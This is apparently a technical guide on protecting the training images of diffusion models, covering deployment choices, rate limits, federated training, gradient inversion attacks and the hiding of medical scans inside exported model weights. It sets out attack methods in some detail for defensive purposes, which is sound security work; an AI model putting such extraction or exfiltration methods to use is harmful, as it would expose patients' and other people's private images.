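| Retraining against triggers | None measured: FID falls from 14.4 to 13.6 | Probably, for known pictures | Mostly, against the one attack tested |

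## Choosing where the finished model runs

A repaired or privately trained model may still retain some of its training images, so the owner also has to decide who can access it. If the original images are stored beside the model file, anyone who breaks into the machine can copy them directly and has no need to extract them from the model. Where the model runs therefore matters most when the model or its output is sent somewhere without the training images.

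### Five placements

| Placement | Query or sampler access | Weight access | Training images | Prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine, owner only | Owner | Owner | Stay with the owner | Stay with the owner |
| Owner's server, outside users | Users get query access, and some sampler access if the features allow it | Owner's staff | Stay with the owner | The owner can read both |
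| Rented cloud machine | Whoever the owner admits | Owner, and in principle the provider's staff | On the provider's disks if training happens there | Pass through the provider's hardware |
| Vendor's service | Owner and invited users | Vendor, and often not the owner | Uploaded to the vendor for fine-tuning | The vendor can read both unless its design prevents this |
| Copies on users' devices | Every user, with full control of the sampler | Every user | Stay with the owner | Stay on each device |

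Rented machines and vendor services are both called "the cloud", but they differ in who runs the software. On a rented machine, the owner installs the model, chooses its features and can run every test described so far. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on uploaded pictures may never hand over the model file. Without it, the owner can't run membership tests that need the weights and has to rely on prompt tests or the vendor's assurances.

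### The case for local hosting

Uploading a collection to a vendor gives the vendor every picture, usually with its caption. By comparison, the MGE attack recovered well under 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, and FineXtract recovered at most 45 per cent of a small fine-tuning set, even by its loose standard. For an owner who would otherwise use a vendor's fine-tuning service, training at home removes a larger exposure than any of these attacks creates.

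Local hosting also keeps prompts out of the vendor's logs. A designer's prompts can reveal an unreleased product, and a doctor's can reveal a patient's condition. Some vendors promise not to keep prompts, but an owner who runs the model locally doesn't have to rely on that promise.

Local hosting also means fewer people can reach the model file, perhaps only one if the machine is isolated. If a new attack appears or a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can take the model down the same day. It can then retrain the model without the scans of any patient who withdrew.

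Local hosting also lets the owner control features that help attackers. The owner can refuse empty prompts, withhold noise estimates and leave out fine-tuning. They can also compare every output with the training images before releasing it, which a vendor could do only if it held those images.

This case assumes that the owner can secure a server. A two-person studio with an unpatched machine may well be easier to break into than a large cloud provider. For such a studio, an isolated machine makes more sense than a server with outside users.

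### Who can still get at the images

Moving a model doesn't change what it retains, and four groups can still reach the images.

Insiders can copy the model file. A model with a billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on a memory stick. The LoRAs that Yao tested would take up about 3 megabytes, small enough to email. Anyone who leaves with the file keeps access to the weights, even if the operator later shuts the model down.

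Permitted users can extract images through the service, and a thief who breaks into the server has the same access as an insider. People who only see published pictures have no access to the model, but some of those pictures may be copies of training images. More than half of the images generated by the chest X-ray model that Dar and colleagues tested were copies. If a hospital ran that model in a locked room and published ten of its images without checking them, about five or six would probably be near-copies of a patient's X-ray.

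### Rate limits, logs and output filters

The programs that count requests, keep logs and filter outputs on a server run on the owner's machine, where users can't edit them. Someone who has the model file runs their own sampling program and can leave out the counting, logging and filtering.

Atrey, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *SODA*, make the same point about small prediction models inside phone apps. These models lie outside the provider's security perimeter, and an attacker can query them offline without limit. They propose shipping the model with a monitor that learns what normal use looks like. The monitor detected hostile use with 89 per cent accuracy within 50 queries. But they assume the attacker cannot read the phone's memory, and someone who has extracted the weights can run them without the monitor.

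A daily limit on image generation can slow an attacker down. In Mei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, unguided sampling with the fast DDIM sampler produced 26 training images among 131,072 generated images, or about one per 5,000. If a service offered their model and limited each user to 1,000 images a day, a user would wait five days on average for each training image. The table compares this user with someone who has the model file and one data-centre graphics card. It also includes the Stable Diffusion results, where the attacker knows the captions.

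| Attack | Training images found | Server user, 1,000 images a day | Holder of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unguided | 26 | 131 days | 70 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, MGE | 141 | Not available | 3 hours |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, unguided | 5 | 250 days | 2.5 hours |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, MGE | 27 | Not available | 6 hours |

The first row is the fairest comparison because the attack is the same in both columns. The file holder finishes about 2,700 times sooner. MGE extracts additional images, but only someone who can intervene in the denoising can use it.

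These numbers need caveats because the CIFAR-10 model and its pictures are small, and the researchers had the training set to check their finds against. An attacker without it would have 5,000 pictures and no sure way to tell which one was a copy. The attacker can look for repeated pictures as a clue, since the MGE run produced nearly 1,100 duplicates besides its 141 distinct images.

Five days is also only an average. Early finds take less time because the easiest images turn up first, and a user with ten accounts would need half a day per image on average. The rate also depends on the sampler. With the slower DDPM sampler, the same model produced one training image per 2,400 generated pictures.

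A good guess at the prompt weakens the limit far more. Yarkoni and colleagues used product phrases as prompts and traced one template per 170 pictures, so a user limited to 1,000 pictures a day would find about six templates. For the chest X-ray model, the same limit would let through roughly 550 copies. Rate limits are nearly useless unless copying is rare and the attacker has to search blindly.

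Logs can help the owner detect an attack in progress, though they don't block it. A generate-and-filter attack submits the same caption 500 times, which few ordinary users do. If the owner later finds that the model had memorised certain images, stored outputs can be checked to see which of those images were released and to whom. But the logs also contain users' prompts, so the owner now holds the same data an outside vendor would, which local hosting was supposed to avoid. Keeping counts of repeated prompts for longer than the prompts themselves would be a reasonable compromise.

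An output filter compares each generated image with the training images and blocks near-copies, so the server must keep some record of the training images. Storing only a short numerical summary of each one is safer than storing the images themselves, though anyone who steals the summaries could check whether an image they already have was in the training set.

A filter's refusals can also reveal which images were in the training set. If an image editor blocks any result that closely matches a training image, a user can upload a suspected training photograph and ask for a very slight change. A refusal means the photograph was probably in the training set. The studies above did not test this, but it follows from how such a filter works. The editor could avoid the problem by checking only generated pictures that differ substantially from the upload.

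### Does editing a photograph give sampler access?

Many services accept a picture along with the prompt. Whether this gives the user sampler access depends on how the program uses the picture. In one common design, the program adds some noise to the upload and then denoises it, with a strength slider setting how much noise is added. In the other, the program starts from pure noise and feeds the upload to the network as a reference, much as it does with a caption.

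The slider offers exactly one cycle of cyclic denoising per request, and the reference design offers none. Product descriptions often don't make clear which design a product uses. According to Apple's *Create high-quality images using Image Playground* (2026), the company's image generator uses a supplied picture as "visual inspiration" and as a starting point, which could describe either design.

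Sharma and Martiniani ran their attack on downloaded models, so the claims below about the slider design are inferences. A blind search for memorised images would be slow, because 10,000 cycles would take ten days at 1,000 requests a day.

Checking whether a particular photograph was in the training data would be much quicker. The noise test that Dombrowski and Kainz ran on known scans takes 16 denoising runs per noise level, so testing ten levels would take 160 requests, well within one day's allowance. A slider therefore probably gives an attacker something close to sampler access if they already have the photograph, but rather little if they don't.

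Before launch, an owner can run training pictures and held-back pictures through the editor at every strength and look for the point where the training pictures start to come back more faithfully than the held-back ones. Capping the strength slider below that point removes most of that difference but makes edits weaker.

### Generators on phones and laptops

Makers of phones and computers often present on-device generation as private. When Apple published tools for running Stable Diffusion on its devices, it gave three reasons to prefer local generation to a server: the user's input stays on the device, the model works without an internet connection, and the developer saves server costs. All three benefit users and developers, but none helps the people in the training images.

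Google released a similar tool for Android. InfoQ (2023) reported that it generates an image entirely on the phone in about 15 seconds on high-end devices and accepts any model with the Stable Diffusion v1.5 design. At that speed, one phone would take about 23 days to generate 131,072 pictures. But an attacker has no reason to use the phone, because they can copy the model to a graphics card. The tool also accepts LoRA files, which carry the risks of a shared fine-tuned model. Google's *MediaPipe On-Device Text-to-Image Generation Solution Now Available for Android Developers* demonstrates a LoRA file made from several pictures of a teapot.

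Both companies have since moved their main image generators off the device. When Apple (2024) introduced Image Playground, the device created every image itself, and users could make as many as they wanted. In the 2026 version, the device sends the user's description to Apple's servers, and Apple limits usage because the new models need so much computing power. Google once described its Pixel Studio app as combining its Imagen 3 model with on-device processing. The app can no longer create images, and Google now directs users to Gemini, its AI assistant (*Create images with Pixel Studio*). Phones still run diffusion models for other purposes, such as sharpening distant subjects in the Pixel 10 Pro's camera.

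The move makes prompts less private but helps protect the training images. Prompts now leave the phone, so users depend on Apple's safeguards. However, the weights no longer sit on millions of devices, and the usage limit slows anyone trying to extract training images. Apple is also replacing the interface that let an app generate images directly from code with one that a person operates on screen. This probably makes automated querying harder, although Apple cites image quality and built-in privacy as the new interface's advantages.

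The training images belong to other people whether the model runs locally or on a remote server. Apple (2026) lists its sources as public web pages, licensed and purchased data, open datasets, user studies and synthetic data, and states that it does not train its foundation models on users' private data. It filters some personal information out of web content, giving social security and credit card numbers as examples. These examples do not include photographs of people's faces on public pages, though people can object to the crawling of web addresses that contain their personal data. Apple published quality ratings when it introduced its 2026 models, but no extraction tests. Its documents are therefore good evidence of how it intends to handle prompts, but provide no evidence of whether its models memorise training images.

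### Stolen weights and encryption

An app that includes a model also includes its weights. Atrey and colleagues explain that if the developer ships the model as an ordinary file, a user can get it from the app's files or, on a web page, with the browser's inspection tools. Encrypting the file, restricting access to it or compiling the model into the app makes the model much harder to extract, unless the attacker can read the device's memory. Apple's programming tool Xcode lets developers encrypt the model file.

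Encryption doesn't protect weights in memory, which is a serious gap for an image generator because the program has to decrypt the weights to use them and they stay in memory for as long as the model runs. Encryption will stop a casual user who looks through the app's files, but it is poor protection for a model trained on patient scans if the devices belong to strangers who can take as long as they like.

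Hiding the model file can also offer less protection than expected. Atrey and colleagues attacked small classifiers that recognised activities from phone sensors, trying to find out every answer the models could give. Hiding the models' inner workings barely changed how much leaked, though it slowed the attack on a neural network from a tenth of a second to 18 seconds, mainly because the attacker no longer knew which of the app's many inputs the model used. An image generator that takes only a prompt has no extra inputs for an attacker to rule out. The attacks did not target training images, so they illustrate the limits of concealment but don't measure the risk to a diffusion model.

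On a server, encryption protects the file if somebody steals a disk or a backup. It does little against an intruder who controls the running machine, for the same reason as on a phone. An owner can limit the damage by storing the training images elsewhere once training ends, so that a break-in exposes only what the model has memorised.

### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is meant to address the remaining weak point, the machine's operator. The processor keeps the operator out of a program's memory and gives the user cryptographic evidence of which software is running. The user's device can then refuse to send anything to a server running the wrong program.

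Apple's version is Private Cloud Compute, which now runs Image Playground. Devices communicate only with servers whose software Apple has publicly logged, and outside experts can inspect the code. Apple says it neither stores the descriptions nor has access to them. It may record a request's approximate size, the feature that sent it and how long it took. Users can also export a report of the requests that left their device. Public code lets outsiders catch a false claim, which an ordinary privacy policy doesn't. But this account of the design comes from Apple, and it is weaker evidence than a published attempt to break the system.

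The same idea could keep a cloud customer's weights and prompts hidden from the company that rents out the machine. Apple has already extended Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres for one of its language models, which suggests that the approach can work on another company's premises. But trusted hardware doesn't change what the model returns. Unless the approved software includes a filter, a permitted user who asks for a memorised picture gets it, and the hardware prevents the operator from noticing.

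Apple also uses a technique called private information retrieval, in which a device fetches an item from a database without revealing which one. For common phrases, the device can fetch a suggested image that Apple generated in advance. A hospital could do something similar with synthetic scans it has already checked. Users would have no access to the model, and the hospital would not learn what they looked up. This works only for requests the hospital can foresee.

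### Splitting the model between device and server

Split inference runs part of a model on the user's device and the rest on a server. *Λ-Split* (Ohta and Nishio, 2023) applied it to Stable Diffusion XL. The device turns the prompt into vectors, draws the starting noise and sends both to the server. The server runs the large denoising network and returns its noise estimate at each step. The device subtracts the noise and decodes the finished picture. The prompt and the picture never cross the network in readable form.

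The arrangement suits devices too weak to run the whole model. In a test with a language model, a 300-token answer took 301 seconds on the device alone, 21 seconds on the server alone and 49 seconds when split between them. For images, each noise estimate contains 65,536 numbers. Storing each number in 8 bits cuts the traffic to about 3 megabytes per picture over 50 steps, and the researchers could see no difference.

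The evidence for privacy is much weaker. Ohta and Nishio intercepted the traffic and showed that each message looked like noise. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how secure the method is in theory, and that earlier researchers trained networks to recover a split model's inputs from similar messages.

Their design also appears to have a more basic flaw. The server keeps its own copy of the unfinished picture and updates it at every step, so it ends up with the finished picture in compressed form. The decoder for Stable Diffusion XL is public, so the server could run it to see the picture. Ordinary encryption already keeps eavesdroppers out, so the server is the main threat to the prompts, and this version does not seem to protect against it.

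Split inference increases the risk to the owner of the training images. The user's device chooses the starting noise and receives every noise estimate, neither of which an ordinary prompt box allows. Webster's one-step test for memorised captions needs no further access. If the server also let the device start at an intermediate step, the user could run cyclic denoising. An owner considering split inference to protect users' prompts should therefore assume that every user has at least partial sampler access, and test the model accordingly.

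## Training across several sites without moving the images

Suppose three hospitals each hold a few thousand scans and want an image generator trained on all of them. More scans would improve the model and delay memorisation, but privacy rules may forbid the hospitals from pooling them. Federated training lets the hospitals train a model jointly without moving the scans, but what the sites exchange can still reveal information about the scans to the other hospitals and the coordinating server.

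### One round of training

*Training Diffusion Models with Federated Learning* (2024) sets out a round for a small number of sites with fairly large collections:

1. A central server sends the current model to every site.
2. Each site trains the model on its own images with the usual loss.
3. Each site sends its changed weights, θₖ, back to the server.
4. The server averages them in proportion to the number of images at each site, nₖ, out of n in total:

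   θ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · θₖ

If the hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, their weights count for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the average. The server then sends out the new model and the next round begins. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) also describes a variant in which each site sends the gradient from a single batch instead of training for longer first. Here, "update" means either kind of message.

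In every round, each site sends out an update computed from its private images and receives a full copy of the shared model. By the end, each partner has the weights of a model trained on everyone's images and can run the extraction and membership attacks that weight access allows. Encrypting the connection protects the updates and the model from outsiders, but the server and the partners still have access to them.

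With only two sites, each can also work out the other's update. For example, when both have the same number of images, if one sent 0.3 for a weight and the new average is 0.5, the other must have sent 0.7. With ten sites, each site can work out only the average of the other nine.

Some methods have the sites share even more. Simple averaging works poorly when the sites have very different images. In *Federated Learning for Diffusion Models* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each site therefore first trains a model on its own images and uploads it. The server generates images from these models and uses them to correct the averaged model after each round. This gave better results than other federated methods on three sets of small pictures. But the server has a separate model from each site, trained on a smaller collection that is easier to memorise. The method assumes that the sites can trust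 the server.

### Recovering a picture from an update

A gradient can reveal the input almost directly. In a layer with two input pixels, one output and an adjustable constant, the gradient for each pixel's weight is the pixel value times the output error, and the gradient for the constant is the error itself. If the pixels are 0.2 and 0.8 and the error is 0.5, the site sends the server gradients of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The server recovers the pixels by dividing 0.1 and 0.4 by 0.5.

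Larger batches make this harder. If the batch also includes a picture with pixels of 0.6 and 0.4 and an error of −0.25, the site sends the sums −0.05, 0.3 and 0.25. The same division now gives −0.2 and 1.2, which matches neither picture.

A diffusion model has many layers, so the server has to search for the picture. This attack is called gradient inversion. The server starts with a guess x̂, computes the gradient that x̂ would have produced, and keeps changing x̂ to bring that gradient closer to the one the site sent, g:

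minimise ‖ ∇‖ε − f(√aₜ · x̂ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, t)‖² − g ‖

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and ε and t are the noise and time step that the site used. The server already has the network f.

*Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that older attacks designed for classifiers recovered little more than the right colours from pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. The paper's own attack, GIDM, uses the trained diffusion model to narrow the search. It first adjusts the model's input noise until the generated picture produces a gradient close to g. Because the model generates every guess, each one is a plausible face or bedroom, but details such as the hair or background may be wrong. GIDM then corrects these by adjusting the pixels directly. In one example, the two stages took 8,000 and 1,500 iterations.

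The table gives SSIM scores, on which 1 means identical.

| Pictures | Does the server know the noise and time step? | Older attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces, 128 × 128 | Yes | 0.30 and 0.39 | 0.91 (GIDM) |
| Bedrooms, 128 × 128 | Yes | 0.26 and 0.37 | 0.99 (GIDM) |
| CIFAR pictures, 32 × 32 | No | Under 0.01 and 0.25 | 0.54 (GIDM+) |

The two high scores come from a set-up in which the server chooses the noise and the time step and sends them to the sites. GIDM+ is for sites that draw both privately, so it has to search for the picture, the noise and the time step together. The noise has as many unknown values as the picture, and Huang, Hong and colleagues report that larger pictures remain difficult for GIDM+. Sites should therefore insist on drawing the noise themselves, which has no downside for them. The paper is unclear whether the small pictures came from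 CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

The attack assumes a server that follows the agreed procedure but examines everything it receives. The comparison with older attacks used gradients from one picture at a time. The results are good evidence that an update can contain enough information to reconstruct a near-copy of a training image. They don't show that a server could recover a hospital's scans from an ordinary round, in which the hospital might train on hundreds of batches before sending an update.

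### Newer attacks and defences

Large batches protect images less than they once seemed to. Carletti and colleagues attacked updates computed from 256 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. An existing attack produced only grainy approximations, so they ran it on public pictures and trained a diffusion model to turn the grainy results into the originals. This raised a perceptual similarity score by up to 46 per cent. However, they attacked an image classifier, which doesn't have the unknown noise that makes a diffusion model harder to attack. The attacker also needs public pictures that resemble the private ones, and the clean-up model may invent convincing details.

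Sending smaller updates is not a reliable defence either. *Images in Motion* (2025) cites an attack that works on heavily compressed gradients. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) applies gradient inversion to federated training in which the sites train only LoRAs.

Sites can add random noise to their updates. With clipping and enough noise, this gives differential privacy, but it lowers image quality about as much as private training at one site does. Adding noise without calculating how much privacy it gives is riskier. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a picture from a noisy gradient, using a diffusion model that needs no training on similar pictures. At every denoising step, the attack pushes the picture towards one whose gradient matches the noisy gradient. Because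 the model also removes visual noise, the attack recovers better pictures than earlier attacks did. The paper considers the gradient of a single picture, so a large batch would make the attack harder.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, try to reduce the damage that noise does to training. They add noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so each update still points partly in the right direction. They report a better balance of accuracy and protection than existing defences on several datasets, including chest X-rays. Their safety proof relies on assumptions about the gradients and does not guarantee differential privacy.

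Secure aggregation hides each site's update from the server. In a simple version, two sites agree on a secret random number for every weight. One site adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each message looks random to the server, but the secret numbers cancel when the server adds the messages. Flower, which makes software for federated training, has published an example that fine-tunes a diffusion model on flower photographs this way.

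The server can then attack only the combined update, which is harder to invert if many sites take part. *Images in Motion* warns that records of which sites took part in each round may help an attacker separate one site's update from the rest. Secure aggregation leaves the finished model unchanged, so it does not stop a partner from extracting images from that model.

### Sending noised pictures instead

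Sites can also avoid exchanging updates. In *Diffusion Federated Dataset* (2025), each site keeps its own model, and the sites combine these models only while generating a shared set of synthetic images. In *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees*, Patel, Zhang and Wang (2025) split the denoising process between a shared model and a private one. They reason that noise hides fine detail before broad layout, so the sites can learn layouts together while each keeps the details of its own images to itself.

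Training works as follows, with the split at step t₀:

1. Each site trains a private denoiser on its own clean pictures, for steps 1 to t₀ only, and never shares it.
2. The site noises each picture that it wants to contribute up to step t₀, just as in ordinary training, and uploads the result.

3. The server pools the noised pictures from all sites and trains a shared denoiser on them, as though they were clean.

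To generate a picture:

1. The shared denoiser starts from pure noise and runs all 1,000 steps. The result looks like one of the noised uploads.
2. The site's private denoiser runs the last t₀ steps and adds the detail.

The server receives no updates from the sites, so gradient inversion doesn't apply. But the private pictures do leave the site, and only the added noise protects them.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on two artificial sites. One had 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures from four classes of vehicle and 50 from six classes of animal, and the other had the reverse. They set the split at step 100. The table shows FID (lower is better) for the vehicle site.

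| Training | FID, vehicles | FID, animals |
|---|---|---|
| Both collections pooled, no privacy | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Site alone | 16.6 | 23.7 |
| Split method | 14.8 | 17.3 |

The site gained most on the animals, of which it had few examples. A classifier trained on pictures generated with the split method was right 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.0 per cent for one trained on pictures from a model the site had trained alone. A similar test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used two sites that each had mostly five of the ten digits. A model trained at one site sometimes drew a 7 when asked for a 4, while the split method drew the rare digits better. Patel and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave tests with real privacy attacks for later.

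### Testing the privacy guarantee

The method aims for local differential privacy, in which each owner adds randomness to its data before sending it, so the owners don't have to trust the server. In a lecture, Patel (2026) explains the idea using a survey that asks students whether they cheated. Each student answers truthfully with probability three quarters and falsely otherwise. No single answer proves whether a student cheated, but the teacher can still estimate how many did. Any given answer is at most three times as likely from a student who cheated as from one who didn't, or the reverse, so the privacy parameter ε is log 3, or about 1.1.

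For the noised pictures, the theorem gives

ε = τ + 2√(τ · log(1/δ)), where τ = 2a · C² / (1 − a)

Here a is the value of aₜ at step t₀, and C is the length of the picture (the square root of the sum of its squared values). For an MNIST picture with C = 10, a split at step 400 and δ = 0.00001, ε is 95. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this looks too large to mean much, but argue that it covers the whole picture and that two-digit values of ε still protect against many strong membership attacks in practice.

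They also give ε for a single pixel, which is 5.2 in this example and 45 for the CIFAR-10 experiment. This ε compares two pictures that differ in only one pixel. It is a weak guarantee for a photograph, because the surrounding pixels usually show roughly what that pixel was, and the owner wants to protect the whole picture.

The theorem can be applied to whole CIFAR-10 pictures. Each has 3,072 values between −1 and 1, so C is at most √3,072, or about 55, and two pictures can differ by at most twice that, about 111. A more intuitive measure of privacy than ε is μ:

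μ = 111 · √a / √(1 − a)

Deciding which of two such pictures an upload came from is as hard as telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart. At μ = 1, a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate flags about 9 per cent of the cases it should. Reaching μ = 1 requires a to be about 0.00008, which first happens at step 965 of 1,000 on the noise schedule that Ho and colleagues used.

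| Split at step | Strength of picture | Strength of noise | μ | ε from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (used for CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.32 | 327 | about 55,000 |
| 400 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 55 | about 1,750 |
| 700 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 9.3 | about 88 |
| 965 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 5.3 |

At step 100, the guarantee gives a whole picture no meaningful protection. The worst case compares an all-black picture with an all-white one, but the guarantee is hardly better for more similar pictures. If two pictures differ by only 0.1 in every value, μ is still about 16, and a test can tell them apart almost every time.

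The upload at step 100 is a grainy version of the photograph. Anyone with a suitable denoiser could clean it up, and a public diffusion model might be good enough. The shared model is also risky, because if it memorises another site's noised picture, a partner can reproduce that picture and clean it up with a private denoiser.

Splitting at a later step protects the images better but leaves less of the denoising to share. At step 700 the fine detail is gone, although a test could still tell two very different pictures apart. At step 965 the upload is nearly pure noise, and the private denoiser has to do almost all the denoising, so the sites gain little from training together.

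Larger pictures make this worse. Two 512 by 512 pixel colour pictures can differ by about 1,770, and μ is still about 11 at step 1,000, so no split on this schedule reaches μ = 1. *Personalized Federated Training of Latent Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* also identifies this problem and adds the noise to compressed pictures instead.

The figures in the table apply only if the site uploads each picture once. If it uploads the same picture 100 times with fresh noise each time, the server can average the copies, which raises μ tenfold. Uploading several similar scans of one patient weakens that patient's protection in much the same way. The method also treats class labels as public, which a hospital could not accept if the label is a diagnosis.

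### A stronger version of the guarantee

The 2026 version of *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* fixes much of this. Before adding noise, each site scales down the values of any picture whose length exceeds a limit, making it fainter. For CIFAR-10, the limit is 15, so two pictures can differ by at most 30 instead of 111. With the split at step 740, ε is about 10 for the whole picture. That is at the weak end of the range researchers usually accept, but much better than 55,000.

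The benefit of training together on CIFAR-10 then almost disappears. A summary of the 2026 version gives an average FID (lower is better) of 27.8 with the split method and 28.2 for a site training alone. The method helped much more on celebrity faces, where FID was 23.1 instead of 32.4, perhaps because faces share a layout that survives heavy noise. Pooling the images without privacy gave 17.0 on CIFAR-10 and 12.7 on faces.

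This version also includes privacy attacks. A membership test on the shared CIFAR-10 model, which was trained for 300 passes over the data, had an AUC of 50 per cent, no better than guessing. An ordinary model scored 53 per cent after 300 passes and 82 per cent after 1,000, so the test provides little evidence of how much the split helped.

The attempt to restore the uploads is better evidence. The researchers ran the noised pictures through the shared model and through a denoiser trained on similar public pictures, and the results looked different from the original pictures. This supports the later split but not the original split at step 100.

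### CollaFuse and the private denoiser

*CollaFuse*, by Allmendinger, Zipperling and colleagues (2026), splits the steps in a similar way. A shared model on a server runs the early, noisy steps, and each site's own model finishes the image. A setting called the cut point determines how many steps the site runs. At zero, the server does everything and trains on all the sites' data. At the maximum, each site trains alone. In between, a higher cut point means the server works with noisier images and each site needs more computing power.

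*CollaFuse* produced better images than separate training at each site. Its main advantage is that small organisations can leave most of the computation to the server. It measures leakage by running attacks at different cut points, whereas Patel and colleagues start from a mathematical guarantee. It assumes that the server is trusted. A hospital that doesn't trust the server should calculate μ for the noisiest and least noisy images it would send, because a cut point that gives good images may leave the uploads recognisable.

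In both designs, the site's private model trains on clean private pictures and can memorise them. A later split protects the site better from its partners, but the private model then does more of the generation and has only that site's smaller collection to learn from. With a split at step 740, the private model is close to an ordinary diffusion model trained on one hospital's scans. The hospital should test it as it would test any such model, keep the model file private, and check every generated scan for copies before sharing it.

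## Exporting a model from a protected site

A hospital can let outside researchers train a model on its scans without releasing the scans. The researchers log in remotely to a secure data store and train the model there, but they cannot download any images. When the model works well enough, they ask the hospital for permission to export the model file. An agency with other sensitive images can use the same arrangement.

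The hospital controls everything until the model file is exported. Exporting it gives the researchers access to the weights, and the file may contain scans that the model memorised by accident or that somebody hid there on purpose. Accidental copies come mainly from models that generate images. Scans can be deliberately hidden in any kind of network without affecting what it produces, so a test that looks for copies in the output would miss them.

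### Scans hidden on purpose

*Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2022) considers an attacker who has permission to use the data store or has stolen an honest user's identity. The attacker can run programs on the scans but can export only a trained model that the hospital has approved. The model must therefore do its official job, such as marking the liver on a CT scan, reasonably well.

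The attacker compresses scans inside the store, carries them out in the network's file, and rebuilds them elsewhere. The network serves only as a container, so the attack doesn't depend on what the network does. The researchers tested it on networks that outline organs and tumours and don't generate images. The risk therefore applies to exported networks in general, including diffusion models.

The main limit is file size. The table shows how large the file had to be to carry 100 scans. ZIP preserves a scan exactly, while learned compression uses a neural network to rebuild a close approximation. The sizes for learned compression include about 600 megabytes for that network.

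| Compression | 100 abdominal CT scans | 100 brain MRI scans |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 13,466 MB | 260 MB |
| Learned, higher quality | 2,800 MB | 692 MB |
| Learned, lower quality | 828 MB | – |

*Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025), from the same researchers, reduced these sizes. A 300-megabyte file could carry at least 100 scans. The rebuilt scans scored about 0.996 out of 1 on a version of SSIM and were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They were also useful to a thief, because a network trained on them learned to outline organs and tumours well enough to work on real scans.

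In this attack, the attacker picks the scans and recovers all of them, whereas accidental memorisation usually exposes only some scans, which nobody chooses. Federated training has the same weakness, because a server operator who also supplies the training software has another chance to take images in each round.

### Noise and fine-tuning before export

A hospital could add random noise to the weights before export, hoping to ruin any hidden data without harming the model. In the 2025 experiments, this completely destroyed the most tightly compressed scans. But an attacker who expected the noise could use a sturdier format, and the scans survived about as much noise as the official task could tolerate. The sturdier format takes up more space, so a 626-megabyte file could carry only 4 CT scans or 42 MRI scans, 30 to 40 times fewer than before.

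Li, Ayache and Delingette call this noise differential privacy, but they chose its strength by how well the model still worked and don't report ε. Even differentially private training wouldn't guarantee protection if the attacker writes the training program, because the program could also copy scans into the exported file, and the privacy guarantee doesn't cover that copying.

The other defence is fine-tuning. The hospital uses its own program to train the model a little further on the model's official task, so that all the weights change. Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, tested a version that changes the network's early layers most. They tried it on two attacks, one of which trains a network to reproduce images as a secret second task. The table shows how similar the stolen images were to the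 originals, measured by SSIM.

| Images | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Early layers changed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Chest X-rays, 224 × 224 pixels | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Chest X-rays, 512 × 512 pixels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

The other attack was a form of the compression attack, and every kind of fine-tuning Thellier and colleagues tried ruined its images. The model's accuracy on the skin photographs fell only from 73 to 71 per cent, but on the larger X-rays, the model that had carried hidden data did not regain its performance after the compression attack. They also warned that attackers could adapt.

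Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* that scans hidden in a model's weights could remain recognisable after fine-tuning, pruning and rounding of the weights, even in a 30-megabyte model. A hospital therefore can't make a model file from an untrusted author safe just by altering its weights.

### What to check before the file leaves

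The most important thing to check is who wrote the training program and who ran it. Researchers can develop their method inside the store, but the hospital can do the final training run itself, from new random weights, with a program its staff have read. It then exports the resulting model and discards the researchers' file. This requires a second training run, and reviewing the program takes time and expertise. The hospital should refuse to run any part of the program that it can't understand. It should also examine any ready-made network researchers want to import, because an imported compression network makes the attack easier to carry out and harder to notice.

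Staff can then compare the file's size with what the task needs. A network with 8 million parameters takes up about 32 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter, so a 300-megabyte file would need an explanation. But many legitimate networks are large. VGG16, a standard network for recognising images, takes up 576 megabytes, and an attacker could choose a design of that size. The hospital can ask whether a smaller network would be enough, which would at least limit how much data a file could carry.

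Extraction and membership tests, run with access to the weights, check for accidental memorisation, but a clean result doesn't rule out scans deliberately hidden in the weights. Fine-tuning the model and rounding its weights stop the cruder attacks, so both are worth adding if the model still works afterwards.

The hospital can also keep the model and give outsiders only query access through a server. If the model analyses scans, though, other hospitals have to send their own patients' scans to the server. If it generates images, the hospital can check the synthetic scans and release those instead.

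If a university team has trained a small network to outline livers, the hospital could reasonably retrain it from reviewed code, test it and export it. A diffusion model trained on a few hundred scans is a much worse candidate for export because such models memorise so much. Li, Ayache and Delingette think a data store is unlikely to allow image generators to be exported at all, because they are so prone to leaking data.

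### When a model counts as anonymous

The results of these tests also matter legally, because the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the member countries' data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even if nobody designed it to reveal that data. Authorities have to judge each case.

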